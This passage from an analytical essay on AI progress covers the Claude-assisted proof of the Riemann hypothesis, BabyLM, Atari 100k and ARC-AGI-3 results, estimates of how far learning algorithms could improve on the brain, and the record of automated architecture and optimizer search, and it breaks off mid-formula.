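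Byrnes also played down the year's results in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could quickly understand the result using concepts they already had, so he considered it a small addition to human knowledge. He said AlphaZero had gone beyond centuries of human play in 72-hour training runs, and that reinforcement learning had done nothing comparable for language models.

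### Autonomous projects in December 2026

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time despite large rewards. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had made a major advance on the distribution of prime numbers but no progress on the hypothesis itself. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, from the same month, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

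Three months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof found with the model. He released the full proof on November 20 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This seriously weakens Byrnes's first answer about who will find the next paradigm, because a system that helps prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 is doing much more than a search engine.

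Byrnes's claim about autonomous projects is harder to test. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians can also tell clearly whether a proof works, whereas it may take months to tell whether a new company or learning algorithm does. By Byrnes's own standard, the proof is strong evidence against him if it created new theory, but if it combined existing ideas and mathematicians can understand it quickly with the concepts they already have, he could treat it like the unit distance result.

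In February he thought language models were much better at imitating what people do in minutes or hours than what they do in days, weeks or months. By December, agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This counts against any fixed limit measured in hours, but it doesn't refute him, because longer tasks don't necessarily require a model to build lasting new knowledge.

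Building a billion-dollar company is still a much harder test. It usually takes years, and capable agents are too new for anyone to have given them that long. One commenter pointed out that most people could not do it either, so failure would not prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Byrnes replied that he chose an obviously distant goal to show how much room for improvement remained, even for models that pass very hard exams.

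## How much room for better learning algorithms does human learning show?

Byrnes bases the case for an undiscovered algorithm on the human brain, which learns from far fewer words than a language model and may use less computation in a lifetime than one large training run. Forecasters use the same comparison to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become before it reaches effective limits, but the size of the gap between the brain and AI depends heavily on what they count.

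### Words and FLOP

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Its main track allows 100 million words, which *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) treats as typical of human language learning. Developers usually train large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Even one trillion words is 10,000 times the child's total.

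The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in data. In the Forethought paper on the software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, or 30 years at 10^15 FLOP a second. Greenblatt's estimate was about a third of that. The largest training runs of 2025 passed 10^26 FLOP, 100 times Davidson and Houlden's figure. Very roughly, then, a person uses 100 times as much compute per word as a language model does. People may need less data partly because they think harder about each piece of it, which would save words but not compute.

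Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP directly, because a brain does not do arithmetic. One way to get 10^15 FLOP per second is to suppose that each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, passes ten signals a second, and that imitating each signal takes one FLOP. If imitating each signal took 100 FLOP, the lifetime total would be 10^26 FLOP, and the compute gap with 2025 training runs would disappear. If much of what neurons do has nothing to do with learning, the total could be far lower. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for training a human-level system is one-fiftieth of Davidson and Houlden's lifetime figure.

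### Why the gap might mislead

A language model starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Evolution may therefore have done part of the child's learning in advance, but the size of the genome limits how much. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to 2 bits, so it holds at most about 6 × 10^9 bits. Davidson and Houlden use a rounder limit of about 10^9. Storing even one bit for each synapse would take 10^14 bits, more than 10,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes therefore cannot list the brain's connections. They must instead supply rules for growing a brain and for learning, and the remaining information has to come from experience.

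This limit still leaves room for a lot of inherited knowledge. Compressed English takes roughly 10 bits a word, so 100 million words also come to about 10^9 bits. In principle, a child could inherit as much information as it will ever hear in speech, although the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

The gap in data efficiency between children and language models may overstate the room for better algorithms, depending on what children inherit. If they mainly inherit a better learning rule, the gap measures real room for improvement, because researchers would have to find such a rule only once. If they mainly inherit specific knowledge, such as expectations about objects, faces or grammar, the gap exaggerates how inefficient today's methods are, because a language model has to learn during pretraining both what children inherit and what they learn.

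Children also see, touch and move, and the people talking to them point at things. Bazin and colleagues note that a child may learn less from words on television than from a parent who is looking at the same object. Simple attempts to give models richer input have not helped much so far. In 2024, no entry in BabyLM's track for text paired with images beat the organizers' baseline models. Captioned images are very different from a child's experience, so this is only weak evidence that sensory input matters little.

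Active choice has a similar record. A child can ask about whatever confuses them and get an answer suited to the question. In 2025 BabyLM added a track in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback, for instance by writing the end of a passage and receiving a corrected version. Scores there were generally lower than in the main text-only track.

The last difference is breadth. Language models learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, while a person takes decades to become expert in one field. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP matched experts in 1,000 unrelated fields, it would have used no more compute than those experts' brains combined. This comparison favors the model because it counts the basics that all the experts learned as children once for each expert. Accounting for breadth could still shrink the gap by several orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how much text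 a model could skip and still become good at one field.

### Language models on a child's budget

Children hear sentences that fit infinitely many grammars, yet they settle on the same complicated rules. In 1965 Noam Chomsky took this as evidence that people are born with limits on which grammars they consider. Transformers have no such limits built in, so BabyLM partly tests whether a general learner can learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

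In the third challenge, in 2025, teams in the main track could train on at most 100 million words of text, which they could repeat up to a total of 1 billion words. The standard collection included 29 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one way, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

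Bazin and colleagues reviewed the contest and related studies and concluded that models trained on child-scale text generally fall short of people on grammar. The models had several advantages. Most passed through their data 3 to 10 times, and the test only requires them to compare two sentences, whereas people can judge a single sentence on its own. The 2024 winner also learned from text that was only about 10% speech directed at children. Bazin and colleagues found that making the text more realistic had mixed effects, and they suspect that children and language models differ in important computational ways.

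In the contest, changes to the architecture or the training objective worked best. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of only predicting the next one. Many teams also tried arranging the text from simple to complex, as children meet it, but ordering it by hand did not consistently help. These results suggest that standard methods do not make the best use of scarce data, though Charpentier and colleagues could not show that any of the gains would last at frontier scale. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

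The BabyLM models could not reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, as large language models can. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the network structures behind this skill form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion text fragments. Their largest baseline model was trained on about 1.6 billion, counting repeats. Young children can learn a new game from a few examples after hearing far less language.

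BabyLM models also use very little compute. That baseline had about 120 million weights, so the usual formula (six times weights times tokens) gives about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP for its training. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second would do that much in 20 minutes. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules limit words and repeats but not FLOP, so a team could use much more. But a larger standard network tends to memorize a small dataset instead of learning general rules from it. The contest therefore compares children with models that get as much data as a child but almost none of the computation. A method that could turn extra computation into better learning would be an advance, but no entry has come close to testing one at the scale of a brain.

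### Two hours of Atari

Games allow a similar comparison for learning by trial and error. The Atari 100k test gives an AI agent 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), that is about 1.85 hours of play, roughly what a person needs to become reasonably good. Researchers then convert the agent's points into a human-normalized score:

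score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the result of pressing buttons at random, and a score of 1 equals the human reference.

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to beat the human reference on the median game within this limit. It learns how the game responds to its moves and uses this to look ahead. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 extended the method to continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints.

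Agents still score far below humans at some games. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* compared several recent agents over five training runs per game. At Alien, the best agent averaged 1,204.5 points, against 7,128 for the human and 184.8 for random play, a human-normalized score of 0.15. At Amidar, the best agent averaged 291.9 points against the human's 1,720, a normalized score of 0.16.

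An average across games can hide such failures. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the field's fixed reference scores for all 26 games. In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the professional human player 30.5. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 1, an agent with 300 points would score more than 10, which would raise its average over the 26 games by 0.4. An agent that learned nothing in Private Eye, where the human got 69,571 points, would lose less than 0.04 from the same average compared with one that matched the human. A useful check is therefore the number of games in which an agent beats the human, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports alongside the averages.

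The human player also knew a lot before starting, such as that monsters are dangerous and ladders are for climbing. The agents start with no knowledge and compensate by training on their limited experience many times. EMERALD, the agent in the 2025 paper on world modeling, needed 17 hours on a consumer graphics card to learn Breakout from less than two hours of play, and another agent, DIAMOND, needed 75. At the card's top speed, 17 hours is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second would use about 7 × 10^18 in 1.85 hours. These amounts are close enough that the human lead in games like Alien probably comes from earlier learning or a better algorithm rather than from more computation during play.

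### Learning a new game at first sight

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well people and AI systems solve problems they have not seen before. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs them, released a third version in March 2026, with 135 small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced this version, measures learning by "action efficiency", the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact. Time spent thinking does not count.

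For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by people, meaning that at least two participants finished it. But in the 25 games with public results, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players beat the easiest game, while only 2 of 14 beat one of the hardest. To score AI systems, ARC Prize uses the median move count of the players who completed a level as the human baseline.

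ARC Prize lists a score of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July 2026 and 99.95% for its successor, GPT-6, in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the strongest version of GPT-6 used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% when the software preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model kept only the notes it chose to write. Standard scores have since improved. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved.

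| Test | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles | about 60% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, private reasoning preserved | 42% of attempts at public games finished | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | the same | 81.2% |

The human and AI percentages for ARC-AGI-3 measure different things, since the human figure counts finished games and the AI figure also depends on the number of moves. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the benchmark's public contest scored 24.03% in 2025, and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

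The best models can now learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, but they train on far more data first. GPT-6 Astra's weights stay the same while it plays, and it works out the rules in its reasoning. Developers gave it that ability through pretraining on an enormous amount of text and further training afterwards. Developers can also train a model on many similar puzzles, as the 2025 contest winner did with synthetic ones. Humans are therefore still more sample-efficient when the training before the test is counted. If models can do more and more of their learning through reasoning, without changing their weights, a more efficient training algorithm will matter less for how quickly they master new tasks, but it would still make each new model much cheaper to train or more capable.

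### Rebuilding the estimate of effective limits

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to their model's ceiling in two steps, with human learning in the middle.

Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train and then does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert. A human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, so the AI's training is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought widens the gap to 2 to 6 OOMs. The 10^28 is a round figure for what Forethought calls "a very toy calculation", and if 10^27 were enough, the gap would shrink to 3 OOMs. But human brains are a working example for this step, since they learn to do research with a lifetime's computation. A discovery that closed a gap of 4 OOMs at once would equal four years of AI progress at the recent rate of 10× a year.

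The second step asks how far human learning is from the best possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of further gains:

| Source of gain over human learning | Estimated factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
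| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The entries on data reflect how little of their lives people spend learning their jobs. An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and much of the material is badly explained. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and learning rules that can use only information near each synapse, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network according to its effect on the final error. The entry for human variation assumes that combining the best genetic differences between people could add more than 100 IQ points.

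Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and suspected that some factors counted the same gain twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 OOMs in their model.

The three entries on data account for 2 to 8.5 of the orders of magnitude above human learning, and the other four account for 2 to 5.5. Under these estimates, a new learning algorithm alone could not achieve all of these gains. AI would also need to find or create much better data to learn from.

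### Does the brain have too little data?

The largest entry in the table comes from the Chinchilla correction to the first scaling laws, under which a network should train on about 20 text fragments for each weight. A brain has about 10^14 synapses. If it takes in one data point a second for 30 years, it gets about 10^9, two million times too few by this rule. Davidson and Houlden conclude that a smaller network with more data could match the brain's performance with far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies trends in AI, calculated for them that this would save 4.5 OOMs of compute.

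The calculation is easy to repeat with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of text fragments, and 1.69 is the error that cannot be removed. With N at 10^14 and D at 10^9, the size term is only 0.007, while the data term is 1.24. Almost all of the avoidable error comes from a shortage of data, and most of the synapses add almost nothing. A network with 3.3 × 10^8 weights trained on 6.6 × 10^9 text fragments has the same total error. Training the brain-sized network would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the lifetime figure, while training the small one would take 1.3 × 10^19, about 46,000 times less (4.7 OOMs).

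But this result also shows that the law cannot describe brains. A network with 330 million weights is smaller than the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion and could not do the work of an educated adult. Either people learn much more from a second of experience than a transformer learns from one fragment of text, or brains use their extra size in a way that transformers do not. In either case, the brain is less short of data than the calculation implies. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance between size and data might be completely different for a brain, which is why their range starts at 10-fold, but the upper end still applies the law to brains almost unchanged.

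### Is the range guesswork?

Readers of the paper objected most strongly to the other factors. One asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely restrict the gain. The same reader asked why better data could not bring a 3,000-fold gain, and worried that a formal model with thousands of simulated runs would make guesses look like evidence.

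Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. The gains beyond human learning were estimated by asking people with relevant knowledge how AI might improve on the brain and how large each gain could be, then having others review the answers. Davidson agreed that the entry for fundamental improvements is especially weak, because it covers everything nobody has thought of yet, and that the paper had probably understated the uncertainty. But Davidson maintained that the list of gains is still somewhat informative, since the interviews might have turned up no large ones.

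The total reaches 14 OOMs only if all seven factors are at the top of their ranges. If the factors were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would average 9 OOMs and usually lie between about 6 and 12. Davidson and Houlden's final range is 4 to 10, with a midpoint of 7, so their allowance for double counting lowers the middle of the range by about 2 OOMs. Correlated mistakes would widen the range again, for example if the people they interviewed all underestimated what a superhuman researcher could find.

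They doubted a higher ceiling mainly because the largest reliable efficiency gain they knew of was about 100-fold in three years, for training a model to the level of GPT-2. Another reader pointed out that this measures how efficiently developers can reach an old level of ability. The ceiling concerns how much better a model could become with the same compute, which may have much more room to improve. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also supports this objection, since it grows at higher levels of performance.

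The reader also mentioned that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought this was a good example but noted that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the brain still does more computation per unit of energy than the best chips. The brain runs on 20 watts, which a rough calculation put about 6 OOMs from a basic physical limit on the energy needed for computing. That figure is about hardware, not learning algorithms, so it shows only that evolution can leave a lot of room for improvement.

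Davidson then raised the upper end of the range above human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year barely changed. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of fitting 15 years into four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

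## What have automated searches for architectures and learning rules found?

Large possible improvements in software matter for takeoff only if AI can find them. Researchers have automated parts of this search since at least the 1980s, and the topic became mainstream after 2016. Most searches in the next few years rearranged the parts of neural networks, while newer ones use language models to write whole designs as code. Some of the results are useful, but people had done much of the work by choosing which options the programs could consider.

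*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can consider, such as every way of wiring together eight permitted operations. The search method decides which designs to try. The evaluation method scores each one, usually by training a small version for a short time, because fully training thousands of candidates would take too much computation. The search method then uses these scores to choose the next designs.

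### Rearranging known parts

The field grew quickly after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). A small neural network, the controller, generated a list of design choices for an image classifier, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. A program built the classifier, trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, and measured its accuracy on images it had not been trained on. When the accuracy exceeded the recent average, the controller became more likely to generate the same choices again.

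The search tested 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips (GPUs) for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). That is at least 16,800 GPU-days. The best network had an error rate of 3.65% after the researchers widened its layers by hand. A similar human design reached 3.74%, and another human design reached 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that carries the running memory in networks like the LSTM. The controller tried 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10^16 cells in the search space. On a small collection of text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and it falls as a model predicts text better. The cell's first steps were much like those of the LSTM.

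Within a year of this result, people invented the transformer, which dropped recurrence altogether. Zoph and Le's search could not have found it. Every cell in the search space combined the current word with a memory of the previous step, so no candidate could compare all the words in a passage at once.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 designs. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate with one small random change, and discarded the oldest design in the population. In a week, 450 GPUs trained 20,000 small networks. An enlarged version of the best design, AmoebaNet-A, classified 82.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best hand-made network of similar size. A version with over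 five times as many weights reached 83.9%.

### Why random choice did nearly as well

Searches like these looked less impressive once researchers compared them with picking designs at random. Li and Talwalkar tried random designs and stopped training the weak ones early. This baseline did about as well as ENAS, a leading search method, with an error rate of 2.85% against ENAS's published 2.89% on CIFAR-10, and a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 on text. A newer method, DARTS, still beat the baseline, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

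In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each search method ten times and compared the designs it chose with single designs drawn at random from the same space. For recurrent cells, the random designs beat two of the three leading methods on average. For image classifiers, the search methods beat random choice by less than half a percentage point.

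The main reason is that the search spaces contained few bad designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, fully trained 214 random designs from the popular DARTS space, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. When they replaced the permitted operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Changing the training recipe shifted accuracy by over three points, whereas the best gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Most of the performance therefore came from the overall layout and training recipe, which people had chosen before the search began.

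The other weakness was the shortcuts used to test candidates. To save compute, many methods let all the candidates share one set of weights instead of training each from scratch. Yu and colleagues checked whether this ranked designs correctly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, it scored −0.004 for recurrent cells and 0.195 for image classifiers. Even full training was unreliable. When Yang and colleagues trained the same 32 designs twice from different random starting points, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.48 on the same measure.

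Search methods work when the tests are good enough. Real and colleagues used evolution to beat random search, and Yu and colleagues clearly beat it for image classifiers when they stopped sharing weights. In another well-studied space, according to *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), picking the best of 2,000 random designs gave 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best design in the space had 94.18%. That gap is large by the standards of the field, but it is only half a percentage point. A better search method can at most find the best design in its space, and these spaces had no room for a large improvement.

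### Starting from the transformer

Google's next searches applied the same approach to the transformer. In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Le and Liang (2019) included the transformer in the starting population and used evolution to modify it for translation. They found that, at large sizes, the result matched the transformer's quality with half the computation. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, a twofold gain is less than eight months of progress.

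*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports that the Evolved Transformer search cost up to $150,000 and used 200 of Google's AI chips. The paper's own search cost about $1,250 and did slightly better in three of four runs. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes a random search that also outperformed the Evolved Transformer, by searching a much smaller space that its designers had chosen carefully.

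In 2021, David So and other Google researchers used an evolutionary search that edited the basic mathematical operations in a transformer instead of choosing among ready-made layers. Most of the advantage of the resulting model, Primer, came from two simple changes. One squares the output of a standard function inside each layer, and the other adds a small filter that mixes information from neighboring words. At 500 million weights, Primer needed a quarter of the training compute of T5, an earlier Google design. At 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third of the compute of an ordinary transformer to reach the same score on tasks with one worked example. The team also found that the advantage grew with compute, which makes Primer a scale-dependent improvement, like the transformer. The fourfold gain equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress, though some of it may come from the choice of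 T5 for comparison.

### Searching for learning rules

The search spaces described so far did not include the learning method. AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) searched for that too. It started with empty programs and could add only basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices. An evolutionary search combined these operations into complete learning algorithms and scored them on simple image tasks. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several other known tricks.

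A search space this open contains new paradigms, but useful algorithms are extremely rare in it. Even for easy tasks, only about one candidate in 10^12 may be any good. Genewein and colleagues argue that adding compute to brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. AutoML-Zero needed a vast number of trials to reach ideas that were decades old, so the same approach would be far too slow at finding a successor to today's methods.

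Google's researchers had more practical success when they started from a working algorithm. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues used evolutionary search to find Lion, a new optimizer for adjusting the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, tracks two running averages for each weight and uses them to set the size of each step. Lion needs less memory because it tracks only one average, and it moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. It cut pretraining compute up to fivefold in some image tasks, but for language models it was only similar to Adam or somewhat better. Jean Kaddour and colleagues then tested Lion on two older language models with a fixed compute budget, and its advantage vanished when they let the standard method finish its normal learning-rate schedule.

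The strongest result is in reinforcement learning, where a hand-designed rule tells an agent what to predict, usually future reward, and how to change its behavior when the prediction proves wrong. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a program could find alternatives to such basic concepts. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gave a much stronger answer. The Google DeepMind team used a second neural network as the learning rule and trained it so that agents following the rule earned more reward.

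The rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an average human-normalized score of 13.86, where the human reference is 1, after leaving out the best and worst quarters of results. But these agents practiced for far longer than the two hours in the sample-efficiency tests. The rule also worked on games outside its training set, and a version discovered on a wider range of games was even stronger. The rule is the clearest case of a program finding a new way for AI to learn, because its agents learned to predict things that no one had specified, such as how uncertain they would soon be about their own moves.

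The agents still trained by gradient descent, and people chose their network and the kinds of signal the rule could use. The rule's value for language models is also uncertain, because the experiments covered games, where rewards are frequent and practice takes little compute. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had rarely compared different ways of learning such rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to this particular method.

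### Language models as designers

Older searches changed designs at random, and most random changes to a program break it. A language model can propose sensible changes because it was trained on a great deal of code and research. EvoPrompting was one of the first systems to use a model this way, according to *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), which also warns that models working only from instructions can waste trials on designs that do not run. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly changing them with language models and testing the results. It has sped up existing code and produced learning algorithms for games with hidden information, including VAD-CFR, a variant of an established method (*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*).

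The most ambitious search for architectures is ASI-ARCH, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It used language models to search for improvements to DeltaNet, one of several designs, including Mamba, that process long texts with relatively little compute. One model proposed an architecture and wrote its code, another fixed errors, and a third analyzed the results. The system could also draw on notes from about 100 research papers. It used roughly 20,000 GPU-hours in all and trained 1,773 designs with about 20 million weights each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, so beating it was fairly easy. The researchers tested about 150 of them at a larger size and counted 105 as better than any existing design of this type.

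They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a leading human design. The paper describes the finalist's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are below one percentage point and are reported without margins of error. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design that the system's scoring guide ranked above DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it. Because the tests can put two known designs in the wrong order by that much, they are weak evidence for a gain of 0.97 points.

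Perplexity, which depends on thousands of predictions, is a steadier measure. On Wikipedia text it fell from 17.00 for DeltaNet to 15.77 for the best finalist. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a transformer with the same number of weights would need roughly 1.6 times as much training data to improve by the same amount. But the finalists took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as DeltaNet to process the same training text, which would cancel most of the benefit. They also used more memory.

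These designs resemble existing human designs. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace the origin of each idea, and it classed only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original. Almost half came from the research notes, and the rest from the system's earlier experiments. Among all 1,773 designs, it classed 10.1% of ideas as original, so the less successful designs had a somewhat higher share of original ideas. The best designs mostly combined familiar filters with gates, which control how much of a signal passes through.

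When the system applied the principles it had learned to three related designs, it improved all of them, by 2.05 points for GLA but only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, which people had already refined heavily. Xu and colleagues also ran the search twice more with a newer language model and got similar progress each time. The system's developers ran all of these checks.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, independent researchers Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested the broader claim that elaborate systems of this kind search better than simple ones. They gave each method $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems. One simple method, which asked a language model for a solution many times and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four problems. Another, which showed the model some of its earlier working programs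 before asking again, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

Changing the problem helped more than changing the method. On one of the nine problems, every method had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints also helped. ShinkaEvolve solved a circle-packing problem in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) disputes how well these simple methods perform and reports worse results for them on three kinds of problem, but the method it proposes is also simple.

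These were mathematical problems, so they provide only indirect evidence about architectures. The results do match the earlier experience with random search, where the search space people had defined mattered more than how a program explored it. Xu and colleagues found a bigger difference between methods. With 120 attempts each, ASI-ARCH produced a usable design 37.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system. But ASI-ARCH had expert notes and software built for this task, which may account for much of its lead.

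### How the finds compare with the transformer

An automated search can find a better arrangement of known parts (a form of tuning), a new component, or a new principle for processing information or learning. Most discoveries so far are of the first two kinds, and developers have adopted the simplest ones.

| Find | Kind of change | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's recurrent cell | New component | Included in Google's TensorFlow software, but transformers soon replaced recurrent networks |
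| AmoebaNet | Tuning | A variant won a contest for cheap training; later image models replaced it |
| Evolved Transformer | Tuning | Little; language models kept the ordinary transformer |
| Primer | New components | Squaring step used in some language models, including nanochat and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 |
| AutoML-Zero | Rediscovery of known principles | None directly, but a later search of the same kind led to Lion |
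| Lion | Simpler optimizer | Used in Google's advertising system and the language model MPT-7B; Adam and its variants stayed more common |
| DeepMind's reinforcement-learning rule | New learning rule, close to a new principle | Research use so far; published in December 2025 |
| ASI-ARCH's designs | Tuning | Free for others to use, with no well-known model built on them |

No automated search has yet produced an advance comparable to the transformer. The largest compute saving these searches have found for language models is Primer's, at fourfold. By comparison, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, and the gap widened with scale. DeepMind's learning rule is a deeper change than Primer, but no one has shown that it produces a gain as large as the transformer's outside games. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency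 gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes, which automated searches are already good at finding. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain came from one architecture, the searches' record so far is much less encouraging.

Some of the failure to find larger steps comes from the way researchers designed the searches. ASI-ARCH ranks each design by the formula

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ loss) + σ(Δ benchmark) + judge]

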